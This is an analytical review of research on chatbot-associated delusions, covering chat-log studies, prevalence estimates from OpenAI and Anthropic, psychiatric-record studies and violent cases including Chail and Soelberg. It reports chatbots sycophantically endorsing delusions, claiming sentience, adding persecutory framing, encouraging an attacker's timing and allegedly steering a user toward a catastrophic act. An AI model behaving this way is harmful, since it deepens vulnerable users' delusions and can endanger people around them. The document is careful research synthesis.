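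*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of personal accounts, analysed 185 reports from users who felt that chatbots had harmed them and from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians found clear signs of delusions in 102 of the reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Of all 185 reports, 57% described social isolation, 23% intensive use and 16% loss of sleep. The sleep figure is probably too low, because the survey did not ask about every symptom systematically and people may not have mentioned it.

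The figure for isolation is hard to interpret. The researchers counted isolation as a consequence of chatbot use, but companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, so some people were probably lonely to begin with. The reported rate of isolation also differed by 54 percentage points between users' own accounts and those of people close to them.

### What real chat logs contain

Chat logs preserve what the user and the chatbot wrote, so they don't depend on memory as personal accounts do. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The participants or their families supplied the logs, which held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some participants answered a public survey and others came through the Human Line Project, the support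 group that also gathered the 185 reports. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o for 81% of messages. They left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the study can describe delusional conversations but can't estimate how common they are.

The team read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes for things users and chatbots did, then later cut the list to 28. One code, for example, covered chatbot messages that endorsed a delusion, and another covered user messages that expressed violent thoughts. The team used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, taking into account the three messages before it. The threshold for a match was seven for most codes and nine for those about harm.

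The researchers then checked 560 of the model's decisions by hand. The decisions matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time. The model missed very little but flagged too much, and the raters rejected 116 of its 299 matches.

On average, 29% of the chatbot's messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.5% of the user's. This difference does not show that the chatbots were leading the users into delusion, since chatbot replies are usually longer and so have more room for a delusional statement. About 65% of the chatbot's messages contained praise or encouragement, and 37.5% gave the user or their ideas some grand importance.

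A chatbot can also add a fear of persecution to an existing belief. In the logs, one user who thought that AI might be sentient shared articles and comments from acquaintances that argued against it. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". This made the belief more like the delusions associated with violence. Other delusions began with fiction. One participant became deeply attached to a character while writing a screenplay with the chatbot and had it play the role.

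Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages at the same stage. They continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. These messages may keep people talking, or the people who are already most absorbed may be more likely to send or prompt them.

The findings on violence are based on much less material. Gemini flagged 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts about others. Two researchers read all 133 and confirmed 82. Only two of the 19 participants had sent five or more such messages. The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in about 60% of cases and discouraged violence in 17%.

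Moore and colleagues give two different rates for how often the chatbot encouraged violence. Their introduction and a chart give a third of cases, but their description of the results gives 17%. The chart also gives 17% as the rate for discouraging violence, so the lower number may be a mistake. Neither rate is reliable, because when human raters checked a sample of Gemini's flags, they accepted only three of ten messages flagged as encouraging violence and three of ten flagged as discouraging it. Those messages came from all parts of the logs, though, and the flags may be more accurate right after a user has mentioned violence.

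In one clear example, a man who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

### A model of influence in both directions

A delusional conversation could look like this even if the chatbot only echoed the user and did not affect their beliefs. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using logs from 19 people gathered through the same support group and journalists' referrals. The two studies are not independent evidence, because largely the same team conducted both with nearly identical data.

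Their statistical model uses only one fact about each message, which is whether it endorses a delusion. It estimates the chance that the next message will do so from the pattern of earlier ones. For a message from the user, the main equation is:

log-odds of a delusional message = a + b₁ × (influence from the chatbot) + b₂ × (influence from the user's own messages)

The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are their logarithm. The term *a* is a baseline that varies from person to person, and the *b* terms measure the strength of each kind of influence. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages, which gives four pathways: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, and each side's influence on itself.

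A second equation describes how influence builds up and fades:

new influence = e^(−λ) × (old influence + new delusional messages)

Each delusional message adds one to the total. The total then shrinks by a fixed proportion at every turn, and a larger λ makes it shrink faster. It rises if delusional messages arrive faster than their influence fades, and falls back towards zero if they are rare.

| Pathway | Strength (*b*) | Turns until influence halves | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
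|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

For a typical participant, the chance that a chatbot message endorses a delusion is about 7% when nothing delusional has come before it. One delusional message from the user raises that to about 21% for the next reply, but the effect is almost gone two turns later. One chatbot reply that endorses a delusion raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%, a smaller effect that fades more slowly.

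The chatbot's influence on itself matters most over a long conversation. After a single delusional reply, the next one has about a 17% chance of also being delusional, even if the user adds nothing. After a long unbroken run of delusional replies, that chance reaches about 81%. The same run would raise the chance of a delusional message from the user to only about 11% through the chatbot's direct influence, though the user's own messages would then start to reinforce one another. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. If they are right, making a chatbot agree less readily would solve only part of the problem, because it would also need to be able to retract what it has already said.

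The researchers tested whether the chatbot affected the user by removing that pathway from the model and fitting it again. The fit became much worse, with a test statistic of 2,988, when anything above about 8 would have been unlikely to arise by chance. Earlier chatbot messages therefore help to predict what the user writes next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

This kind of prediction does not prove cause. If a user becomes more manic during the night, the mania may make both the user's and the chatbot's messages more delusional. The labelling could also create some of the pattern, since the language model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, and a delusional message among those may have affected the next label. The statistical model resets all influence to zero when a new conversation starts, so it cannot be used to test the effect of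 ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. It also measures what people write, and someone can repeat a belief many times without becoming more convinced of it.

### Cause, symptom or coincidence

Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who wrote up Ms A's case, describes three possibilities in an article from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026). Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of psychosis, it may trigger psychosis in someone who would not otherwise have had it, or it may make an illness worse or bring it on sooner. He illustrates the first with a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, though nobody thinks the showers cause the mania.

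Reverse causation, the idea that illness drives chatbot use, fits much of what happened to Ms A. She was short of sleep and looking for a message from her brother before ChatGPT encouraged her, and her doctors had not ruled out bipolar disorder when she left hospital. It also fits the finding by Bergson and colleagues that most of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use were in a first episode. People at that stage have strange new ideas and often no doctor, so they might well take the ideas to a chatbot. But even when illness leads someone to use a chatbot heavily, the replies can still make the illness worse.

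Alternatively, AI may simply be the latest theme for an old kind of delusion, as Carlbring and Andersson argue. Nobody concluded from delusions about radio and television that broadcasting caused schizophrenia. On this view, Ms A would have become ill anyway and found her brother in some other medium. Carlbring and Andersson accept, though, that a chatbot differs from a book or a film because it answers. Pierre and colleagues, who read Ms A's chat logs, go further and conclude that the chatbot helped to form her delusions.

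Her relapse is harder to attribute to the chatbot. After she left hospital, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She began using ChatGPT again, named it Alfred and asked it to act as a therapist. By then it ran on a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she slept badly because of air travel and again came to believe that she was in contact with her brother. This time she also thought that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital.

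Pierre and colleagues say that these delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. Lack of sleep, taking a stimulant and not taking an antipsychotic may have been enough to cause the second episode. They might not have been enough to cause the first, because people who have been psychotic once are more vulnerable afterwards. She also kept using chatbots heavily between the two episodes. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in her care, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

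Some cases in which psychosis and heavy chatbot use occur together must be coincidence, because so many people use chatbots. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026. If 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, which is close to the usual estimates, about 225,000 of those users would have one even if chatbots had no effect. Many would have talked to ChatGPT about their beliefs beforehand, and journalists could find hundreds of alarming stories among them. Coincidence can explain why the two so often occur together, though not what the chatbots wrote.

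The timing of the cases is weak evidence that chatbots contributed to the harm. Most of the 86 reports to the Human Line Project that dated the start of the harm placed it between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory and released an update that, by its own account, made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. However, chatbot use was growing at the time, the press began covering such cases in the spring, and people answering the survey, which opened in August, were most likely to report something recent.

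The Vanderbilt records have a similar weakness. Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases (86%) after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, in about 57% of the study period. But far more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had more reason to ask about them.

Computer simulations avoid some of these problems, because a researcher can alter the chatbot and keep everything else the same. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a user who revises each belief exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user could become dangerously confident of something false when talking to a sycophantic chatbot, partly because of the sycophancy. Preventing the chatbot from making false claims did not remove the effect, and neither did telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. One likely reason is that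 true statements can still mislead if the chatbot picks only those that agree with the user.

The simulation shows that the loop can happen in principle, but not how often it happens in people, who may interrupt it by talking to friends, losing interest or sleeping. A person can also be confident in a false idea without having a clinical delusion.

Chatbots probably reinforce delusions that are already present or just forming. The chat logs show them doing so, and the statistical model suggests that this reinforcement affects what users write next. The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who were not heading towards it is much weaker. Vanderbilt's raters identified only three possible cases, and even Ms A, the best-documented new case, had several other risk factors.

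### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Chat logs with reliable dates, linked to medical records, would best test whether illness drives chatbot use or chatbot use worsens illness. If illness drives use, sleep loss and odd ideas should appear before use increases. If the chatbot makes people worse, its affirming replies should come before they become more convinced of their delusions, even when their sleep and medication have not changed. In 2026, UCSF and Stanford University announced a study that would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment histories. It would be most useful if it included patients who used chatbots heavily without getting worse, since neither of the existing chat-log studies had such a group for comparison.

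Researchers could test the idea that AI is merely a new theme in delusions by counting all new cases of psychosis as well as those that involve AI. If AI has only replaced radio and television, delusions about it should become more common while the total number of new cases stays level. A chatbot that worsens existing illness might not change that total either, so researchers would also need to look for longer episodes, more relapses or more patients stopping treatment.

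Changes to a chatbot can serve as natural experiments, because the company makes them for millions of people at once, for reasons unrelated to any one user's health. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, probably too soon for any effect to show up in hospital statistics. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, and that change lasted. If GPT-4o had been making people ill, admissions among ChatGPT users should then have fallen relative to those among users of other chatbots. Only OpenAI knows who used which model and when, so such a study would need its cooperation.

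A randomised trial would be even more convincing. Mehta and colleagues rule out deliberately exposing people to a chatbot that encourages delusions, which would be unethical, but a company could randomly give some users extra protection and compare them with everyone else. *AI Psychosis* (2026) suggests one form of protection, because the user's delusion-related language increased much less over the conversation when the AI's replies took account of how much of it the user was currently producing. The study measured only wording, so a trial would also have to track users' conviction, sleep and hospital admissions.

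## How many chatbot users are delusional, and how many harm others

Companies and clinicians need to know how many chatbot users are delusional and how many of those users hurt someone, whether or not the chatbots are to blame. Two developers and several groups of researchers have published figures that help estimate the number of delusional users. There is very little data on how many of them hurt others, so any estimate has to rely on what psychiatrists already knew about violence and psychosis.

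### OpenAI's weekly figure

The best-known estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), is that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so Au Yeung and colleagues put the number of people at roughly 560,000. At the same rate, the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) would include about 630,000 such people.

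Most of the flagged users probably did not spend whole nights discussing a delusion. Dividing the two percentages shows that they sent, on average, about a seventh as many worrying messages as the average user sends in total. If the average user sends 20 messages a week, the average flagged user sends about three worrying ones.

OpenAI calls the estimate an initial analysis and warns that it may "change materially" as its methods improve. The company accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases, and when a condition is this rare, even a low false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the count. The count also misses people who never mention their beliefs to ChatGPT. Au Yeung and colleagues add that the figure can't separate AI-associated delusions from any other psychosis. They and Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based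 chatbots*, also note that nobody outside the company has validated it. The true number could be well above or below 560,000.

The figure is also weekly, although Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) gives it as monthly. Over a year, the total would still be 560,000 people, or 0.07% of users, if the same people showed signs every week, but 29 million, or 3.6%, if they were different people each week. Psychotic and manic episodes usually last for weeks or months, so the total is probably nearer the lower figure, though people wrongly flagged in a single week would raise it.

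### Why the figure says nothing about cause

If 1% of adults have a psychotic disorder, as the earlier estimate for the United States assumed, then about 8 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users would have one, which is 14 times OpenAI's figure. The gap is not surprising, because many people with a psychotic disorder are well in any given week, often thanks to medication, and some of those who are ill won't tell a chatbot what they believe. If one in twenty of the 8 million were acutely ill in a given week and wrote something that showed it, that would be 400,000 people, before counting anyone with mania.

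So we can't tell from OpenAI's 0.07% whether ChatGPT made many people worse or none. Nobody knows exactly how many ill users to expect, and the percentage covers a single week, with no comparison group or earlier measurement.

### Anthropic's count of conversations

The closest thing to a later estimate from another developer comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated how far each remaining conversation could distort the user's view of reality. It gave the worst rating, "severe", when Claude had confirmed a delusional belief, for example about a government plot, or had supplied made-up information.

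About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, were severe in this sense. This is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence, because OpenAI counted users who seemed ill, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude responded badly. Their figure would include a healthy user's conversation if Claude invented facts, but not an obviously deluded user's if the reply was sensible. One person could also account for dozens of conversations. The ratings are approximate, because Opus's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

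In some of the severe conversations, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were stalking them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Beliefs of this kind are the most closely linked to violence. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on it appeared in 0.048% of all conversations. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* describes people who sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and some who ran into legal trouble.

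Nobody can work out a rate of violence from this data, however, because the first filter also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. This made sense for Sharma and colleagues, who were studying whether Claude undermines people's own judgment and did not want it to empower someone with a harmful aim. But the filter might have removed a conversation in which a man told Claude he was going to attack the people he believed were persecuting him.

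Anthropic also reports that conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorting users' beliefs, values or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, which are a different and less representative set. The company can't tell whether Claude, its users or their rating habits changed.

### What doctors wrote down

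Researchers who use health records don't have to guess from a chat whether someone is ill, because a clinician has met the patient. The Danish study mentioned earlier, by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, covered 53,974 psychiatric patients seen between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients.

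Delusions were the main problem for 11 of the 38 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. Aarhus University's *New research* describes the harm as "primarily" worsened delusions, which overstates their share, since delusions were the largest category but made up less than a third of the cases. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, such as talking through problems or learning about their illness.

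The 11 patients with delusions are about one in 4,900 of the people whose records the researchers searched. Østergaard thinks many more cases went unrecorded, and told NR Times (*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*) that the study shows "only the tip of the iceberg". Clinicians did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "AI" or a product such as Replika. However, Østergaard also attributes part of the increase over time to staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

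In the larger and more recent Vanderbilt study, Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, then kept only those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, which is 0.013%, or about one in 7,700, of all the people whose records they searched.

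Bergson and colleagues' figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's percentages are shares of users and messages in a week, so the figure does not "converge" with those percentages, although Bergson and colleagues write that it does. Their denominator also includes everyone treated for anxiety, depression or anything else, although only people diagnosed with psychosis could be counted as cases. If 5% of the patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among them would be 0.26%, which is 20 times as high.

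At Vanderbilt's overall rate, a clinic with 1,000 patients would most likely see no cases in that time. John Torous told the Harvard Gazette that the expected wave of patients never reached him, which is what one would predict at that rate even if chatbots were harming a fair number of people nationally. But according to Becker's Behavioral Health, one Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a single year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. That is a quarter of the 28 cases the records search found in over three years. Some of the seven may be among the 28, but the psychologist's count suggests that a clinician who asks about chatbots finds more cases than a keyword search does.

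### The 185 reports of harm

Of these sources, only Morrin and colleagues' analysis of 185 survey reports includes a count of harm to others. Delusions were described in 102 of the reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated them. Users wrote 95 of the 185 reports, and people close to a user wrote the other 90. Two clinicians read each report, and a third settled disagreements.

Only 11 of the 185 reports mentioned an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. The form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses, so this low count does not show that chatbots mostly affect people with no history of psychosis. Among users reporting on themselves, eight of 95 (8.4%) mentioned an earlier diagnosis, which is well above the share of the general population with a psychotic disorder.

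The clinicians counted harm to others in five reports, three from users and two from other people. They did not agree well on which reports these were. Before the third clinician stepped in, the pairs had given the same rating 93.5% of the time, which sounds good until one considers how rarely the subject came up. Two raters who both answered "not mentioned" almost every time would agree on nearly everything, even if they never picked out the same violent incident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

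kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa for harm to others was 0.27, the lowest of any item in the study, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 91% agreement. The pairs disagreed on about 12 reports, more than twice the five that finally counted. They always agreed on death by suicide, which is much harder to misread.

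The form for relatives may also have missed some violence. It had boxes for arrest, divorce and financial loss, among others, but none for harming someone else, so violence was recorded only if a relative thought to write it in. Nine reports mentioned an arrest, though people can be arrested for many things besides violence.

Five out of 185 is 2.7%, but this sample can't show how likely a delusional chatbot user is to hurt somebody. People filled in the form because something had gone badly wrong, so serious outcomes are more common in the sample than among delusional users generally. But some of the worst cases are probably missing, since a user in prison can't easily fill in a web form and a family facing a trial may have been told to keep quiet. People who are still deluded may also see nothing to report. Anthropic found that users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs continued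 to rate the conversations favourably.

Comparisons within the sample are somewhat more reliable. Harm to others appeared in fewer reports than suicidal thoughts (11) and in far fewer than hospital admission (39). This agrees with the published cases, where users mostly harm themselves.

### The missing denominators

A rate is the number of cases divided by the number of people who could have become cases. Each source has a different pair of numbers.

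| Source | Cases | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users in one week | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up | 1.5 million conversations in one week | 0.076% |
| Danish records | Patients whose delusions a chatbot may have worsened | 53,974 psychiatric patients over 33 months | 0.02% |
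| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use | 215,712 mental health patients over 40 months | 0.013% |
| Morrin and colleagues | Reports that describe delusions | 185 reports of harm | 55% |

The estimated risk depends heavily on the denominator. Vanderbilt's 28 cases are 0.013% of the people in mental health care there, but 62% of the 45 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned their own chatbot use. The other 17 used chatbots harmlessly. A doctor would want to know how many of the psychotic patients who use chatbots get worse, and neither percentage measures that. Measuring it would require asking every patient about chatbots, including those who are doing fine, because doctors have little reason to record harmless uses such as finding a recipe with ChatGPT.

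Press reports and lawsuits don't show how many chatbot users their cases are drawn from. An editor will run a story about a man who killed someone after talking to a chatbot, but not one about a man who believed for a month that ChatGPT was conscious and then went back to work. Diel and colleagues warn that such cases don't represent the population or show what caused the harm. Adding more of them solves neither problem. Abesadze and colleagues refer to 35 "reported instances" of psychosis linked to AI, but nobody knows whether that is 35 out of a thousand or out of a million. Other evidence is scarce, since only seven of the 119 articles that Diel and colleagues reviewed dealt mainly with AI psychosis.

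### How rare harm to others is

Neither records study reports how many patients hurt someone. The Danish researchers sorted cases by the patient's main symptoms, which left no category for violence. Even if Bergson and colleagues had checked all 28 of their patients for violence and found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, because the group is so small.

A forensic psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in 2025, and in two of them chatbot use had intensified delusions before the crime, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. Both had messianic beliefs. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%, and defendants who see a forensic psychiatrist are much more likely than other defendants to have a mental illness. Because the figure is a share of violent defendants,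 it also can't be used to estimate how many people with chatbot-fed delusions never hurt anyone.

The best remaining option is to assume that delusional chatbot users are about as violent as other people with psychosis, and then consider whether this is likely to overestimate or underestimate the risk. Nielssen and Large found one homicide a year for every 9,090 treated patients. If all 560,000 users in OpenAI's figure had psychosis, and the number stayed steady through the year, they would commit about 62 homicides, or one for every 13 million ChatGPT users. The rate before first treatment is much higher, at one homicide for every 629 people who become psychotic. By the earlier calculation, 225,000 ChatGPT users would have a first episode each year, and at this rate they would commit about 360 homicides before treatment.

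These estimates are crude, because OpenAI's count includes mania and false alarms, and homicide rates differ widely between countries. But both estimate how many killings to expect if chatbots have no effect on violence. Journalists and courts have linked far fewer killings to chatbots, so the known cases alone can't show that chatbots have made such killings more common. They don't rule out an increase either, because a killer's chat history usually becomes public only if an investigator looks for it and someone discloses it.

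Less serious violence is more common. The studies of psychosis described earlier found rates from about 2% a year among outpatients with few other risk factors to 13% among people in a first episode, and most of the violence in the first-episode group did not cause serious injury. Delusional chatbot users could be less violent than the people in those studies, because their beliefs are more often grandiose than persecutory. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, 58 of the 102 people with delusions had grandiose beliefs and 35 had persecutory ones. Delusional users could also be more violent, because many are in a first episode and untreated, and because a chatbot can strengthen a persecutory belief.

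On this evidence, the great majority of people who are delusional while using a chatbot will not hurt anyone. Perhaps a few in a hundred will be violent in some way over a year, and between one in several hundred and one in several thousand will kill someone, with the higher risk among those who have never had treatment. The range for killings comes entirely from patients studied before chatbots existed, and could be too high or too low.

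## Recorded cases of delusional users who turned to violence

Journalists, police and lawyers have identified only a few people who became violent, or prepared to, after discussing delusional beliefs with a chatbot. The evidence ranges from a judge's findings after six days of psychiatric testimony to untested claims in lawsuits. The cases can be compared by whether the person was psychotic and who says so, whether the chatbot supplied or strengthened a motive, whether it helped with means or planning, and how much a court has established.

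### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, and dropped the weapon when told to. He later pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. Three psychiatrists gave evidence about his mental state. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out what the judge accepted and why.

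The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic. The two who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had. He had described seeing and hearing angels, and believed that one of them, Sarai, was speaking to him through the Replika app. The prosecution's expert, Professor Blackwood, thought Chail had been lonely, angry and depressed but not psychotic, and that he controlled the angels and knew they were imaginary. Chail had called himself "a delusional mad bastard" in his journal, and had asked Sarai whether she loved him only because of her programming.

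Hilliard sided with the doctors who had treated Chail. If Chail had controlled Sarai, he should have been able to summon her whenever he liked, but she disappeared after he started antipsychotic medication, and the prospect of losing her distressed him. He had sometimes questioned whether she was real but kept insisting that they would be together after his death. Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by 25 December and that the psychosis had begun no earlier than September.

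Chail told Blackwood that he had already decided in early 2021 to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar in British-ruled India. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, partly to get close to the royal family. Hilliard was sure that Chail was not psychotic at that point, and concluded that the idea of killing her "was not itself a product of mental illness". Chail's psychosis developed later and incorporated an idea that already preoccupied him.

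Chail bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, so the chatbot did not give him the idea or the weapon, but it encouraged him over the next three weeks. When he asked on 13 December whether he was mad or delusional, it replied that it did not think so. On 22 December, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could.

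Dr Brown, one of the Broadmoor psychiatrists, thought Chail's loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to this encouragement. Blackwood also thought the chatbot might have reinforced his intentions. Their agreement about the chatbot's likely influence, despite their disagreement about the diagnosis, suggests that a person need not be psychotic to be influenced in this way. Chail told Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motivation.

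The chatbot also discouraged Chail. On 11 December, after he said he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Chail later told police that he remembered these words while hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of them. Hilliard accepted this explanation. The chatbot may have strengthened Chail's resolve for three weeks and then helped to stop him, so its overall effect is hard to judge.

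The chatbot, Sarai, gave Chail almost no practical help. He looked for a gun on the dark web, bought his equipment online and used ordinary internet searches to find out about the Queen's movements. According to his journal, Sarai told him that his target would be at a castle, which was too vague to help him find her.

Hilliard, the judge, sentenced Chail to nine years in custody and a further five years on licence. Chail was to stay in Broadmoor until well enough to move to prison. Hilliard reduced the sentence because of Chail's mental disorder but still held him significantly responsible, since he had formed the plan while he was well. The court was deciding Chail's responsibility and did not have to rule on whether Replika had caused anything.

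### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Soelberg killed himself after killing his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, so no criminal court will examine his state of mind. The Independent reports that he had a history of mental health struggles, which is vaguer than a diagnosis. His chats are better evidence, because they show that he believed his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents. If he held these beliefs as firmly as the chats suggest, they were persecutory delusions.

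The claim that ChatGPT contributed to the killing comes from two lawsuits. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, is suing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft and others (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025). Soelberg's estate has also sued, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*. Both estates therefore have an interest in showing that the chatbot was to blame.

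The bank alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly told Soelberg that he was a target because of his divine powers. According to the complaint, as quoted by Fortune (2025), one message about his supposed enemies read, "They're terrified of what happens if you succeed." The bank also alleges that ChatGPT never suggested that he see a mental health professional.

It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT gave Soelberg new beliefs or only strengthened those he had. He had switched off his mother's printer because it blinked whenever he walked past, and this upset her. According to 860 AM The Answer, ChatGPT then told him that the printer was watching him through "passive motion detection and behavior mapping". He was already suspicious of the printer, but the reply gave him a technical explanation he may not have thought of himself. His belief about the poisoning came later.

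None of the publicly available chats discusses killing his mother or himself, but lawyers are still seeking the transcripts from the days before the killing. Those could contain help with planning, advice to get treatment or nothing relevant. The public chats are good evidence that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, but without the missing transcripts they only weakly support the conclusion that it gave him no practical help.

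### Jonathan Gavalas

Gavalas, a 36-year-old American, died by suicide in October 2025. His father's lawsuit alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini had convinced Gavalas that it was his sentient wife, that he had to free it and that federal agents were after him. The suit also alleges that Gemini guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport, according to *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026).

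In most of these cases the chatbot is said to have agreed with ideas the user already had, but here the father alleges that Gemini called for the attack. If that is true, it supplied a target and a plan as well as a motive, although knowing where to go does not give someone the technical ability to cause mass casualties.

Accounts of the lawsuit agree that no attack happened but differ about how far Gavalas went. The headline on O'Brien's article describes him as resisting the call for a "mass casualty" event, while other summaries describe an attempt to carry one out. The difference matters for judging the danger he posed, because a man who sets out and finds no target may try again, while one who refuses probably will not.

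The beliefs his father describes would be delusional if Gavalas was fully convinced of them. But the description comes from one side of a lawsuit, and a lawyer drafting a complaint against Google has little reason to dwell on any illness that began before Gavalas used the chatbot. The full chat logs would show who first mentioned the airport, and whether Gavalas at times thought he was taking part in a story.

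### Alexander Taylor and Adam Hourican

Doctors had diagnosed Taylor, a 35-year-old American, with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, so the evidence of his psychotic illness does not depend on his chats. He believed that a conscious being called Juliet was speaking to him through ChatGPT, and later that OpenAI had killed her. On 25 April 2025 he told ChatGPT that he was going to die that day and that the police were on their way, and its safety messages appeared only then. Shortly afterwards he ran at police officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

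Taylor's grief and anger depended on the chatbot, since Juliet existed only in his conversations with it. But his illness predated Juliet and might have produced a different delusion if he had never used ChatGPT. He ran at police officers, not the people he blamed for her death, and he seems to have wanted the police to kill him. He put the officers in danger, but what he did looks at least as much like a suicide as an attack on an enemy. ChatGPT gave him no technical help.

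One of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied came from a man who also believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend. He may have been Taylor, so adding the researchers' cases to those reported in the press could count some people twice.

Hourican used Grok, xAI's chatbot, and armed himself against attackers who did not exist. His fear was persecutory, like the beliefs most closely linked to violence, but being convinced of a false threat is not enough for a diagnosis, since people can also believe a frightening falsehood because a source they trust told them it was true.

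His case differs from Chail's because a man who expects to be attacked can become violent without a grudge, a target or a plan. The person most at risk is whoever comes to the door, perhaps a neighbour, a relative or a police officer checking on him. A developer searching his conversations for threats could miss the danger, since someone in his position would write about what other people were going to do to him.

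### The North Carolina lawsuit

In November 2026 James Gates, a cybersecurity professional from Charlotte, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. He alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him as their marriage was breaking down. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, he had fallen violently ill from an unknown cause, and months later found her handwritten list of substances and doses, with a reminder to clear her conversations.

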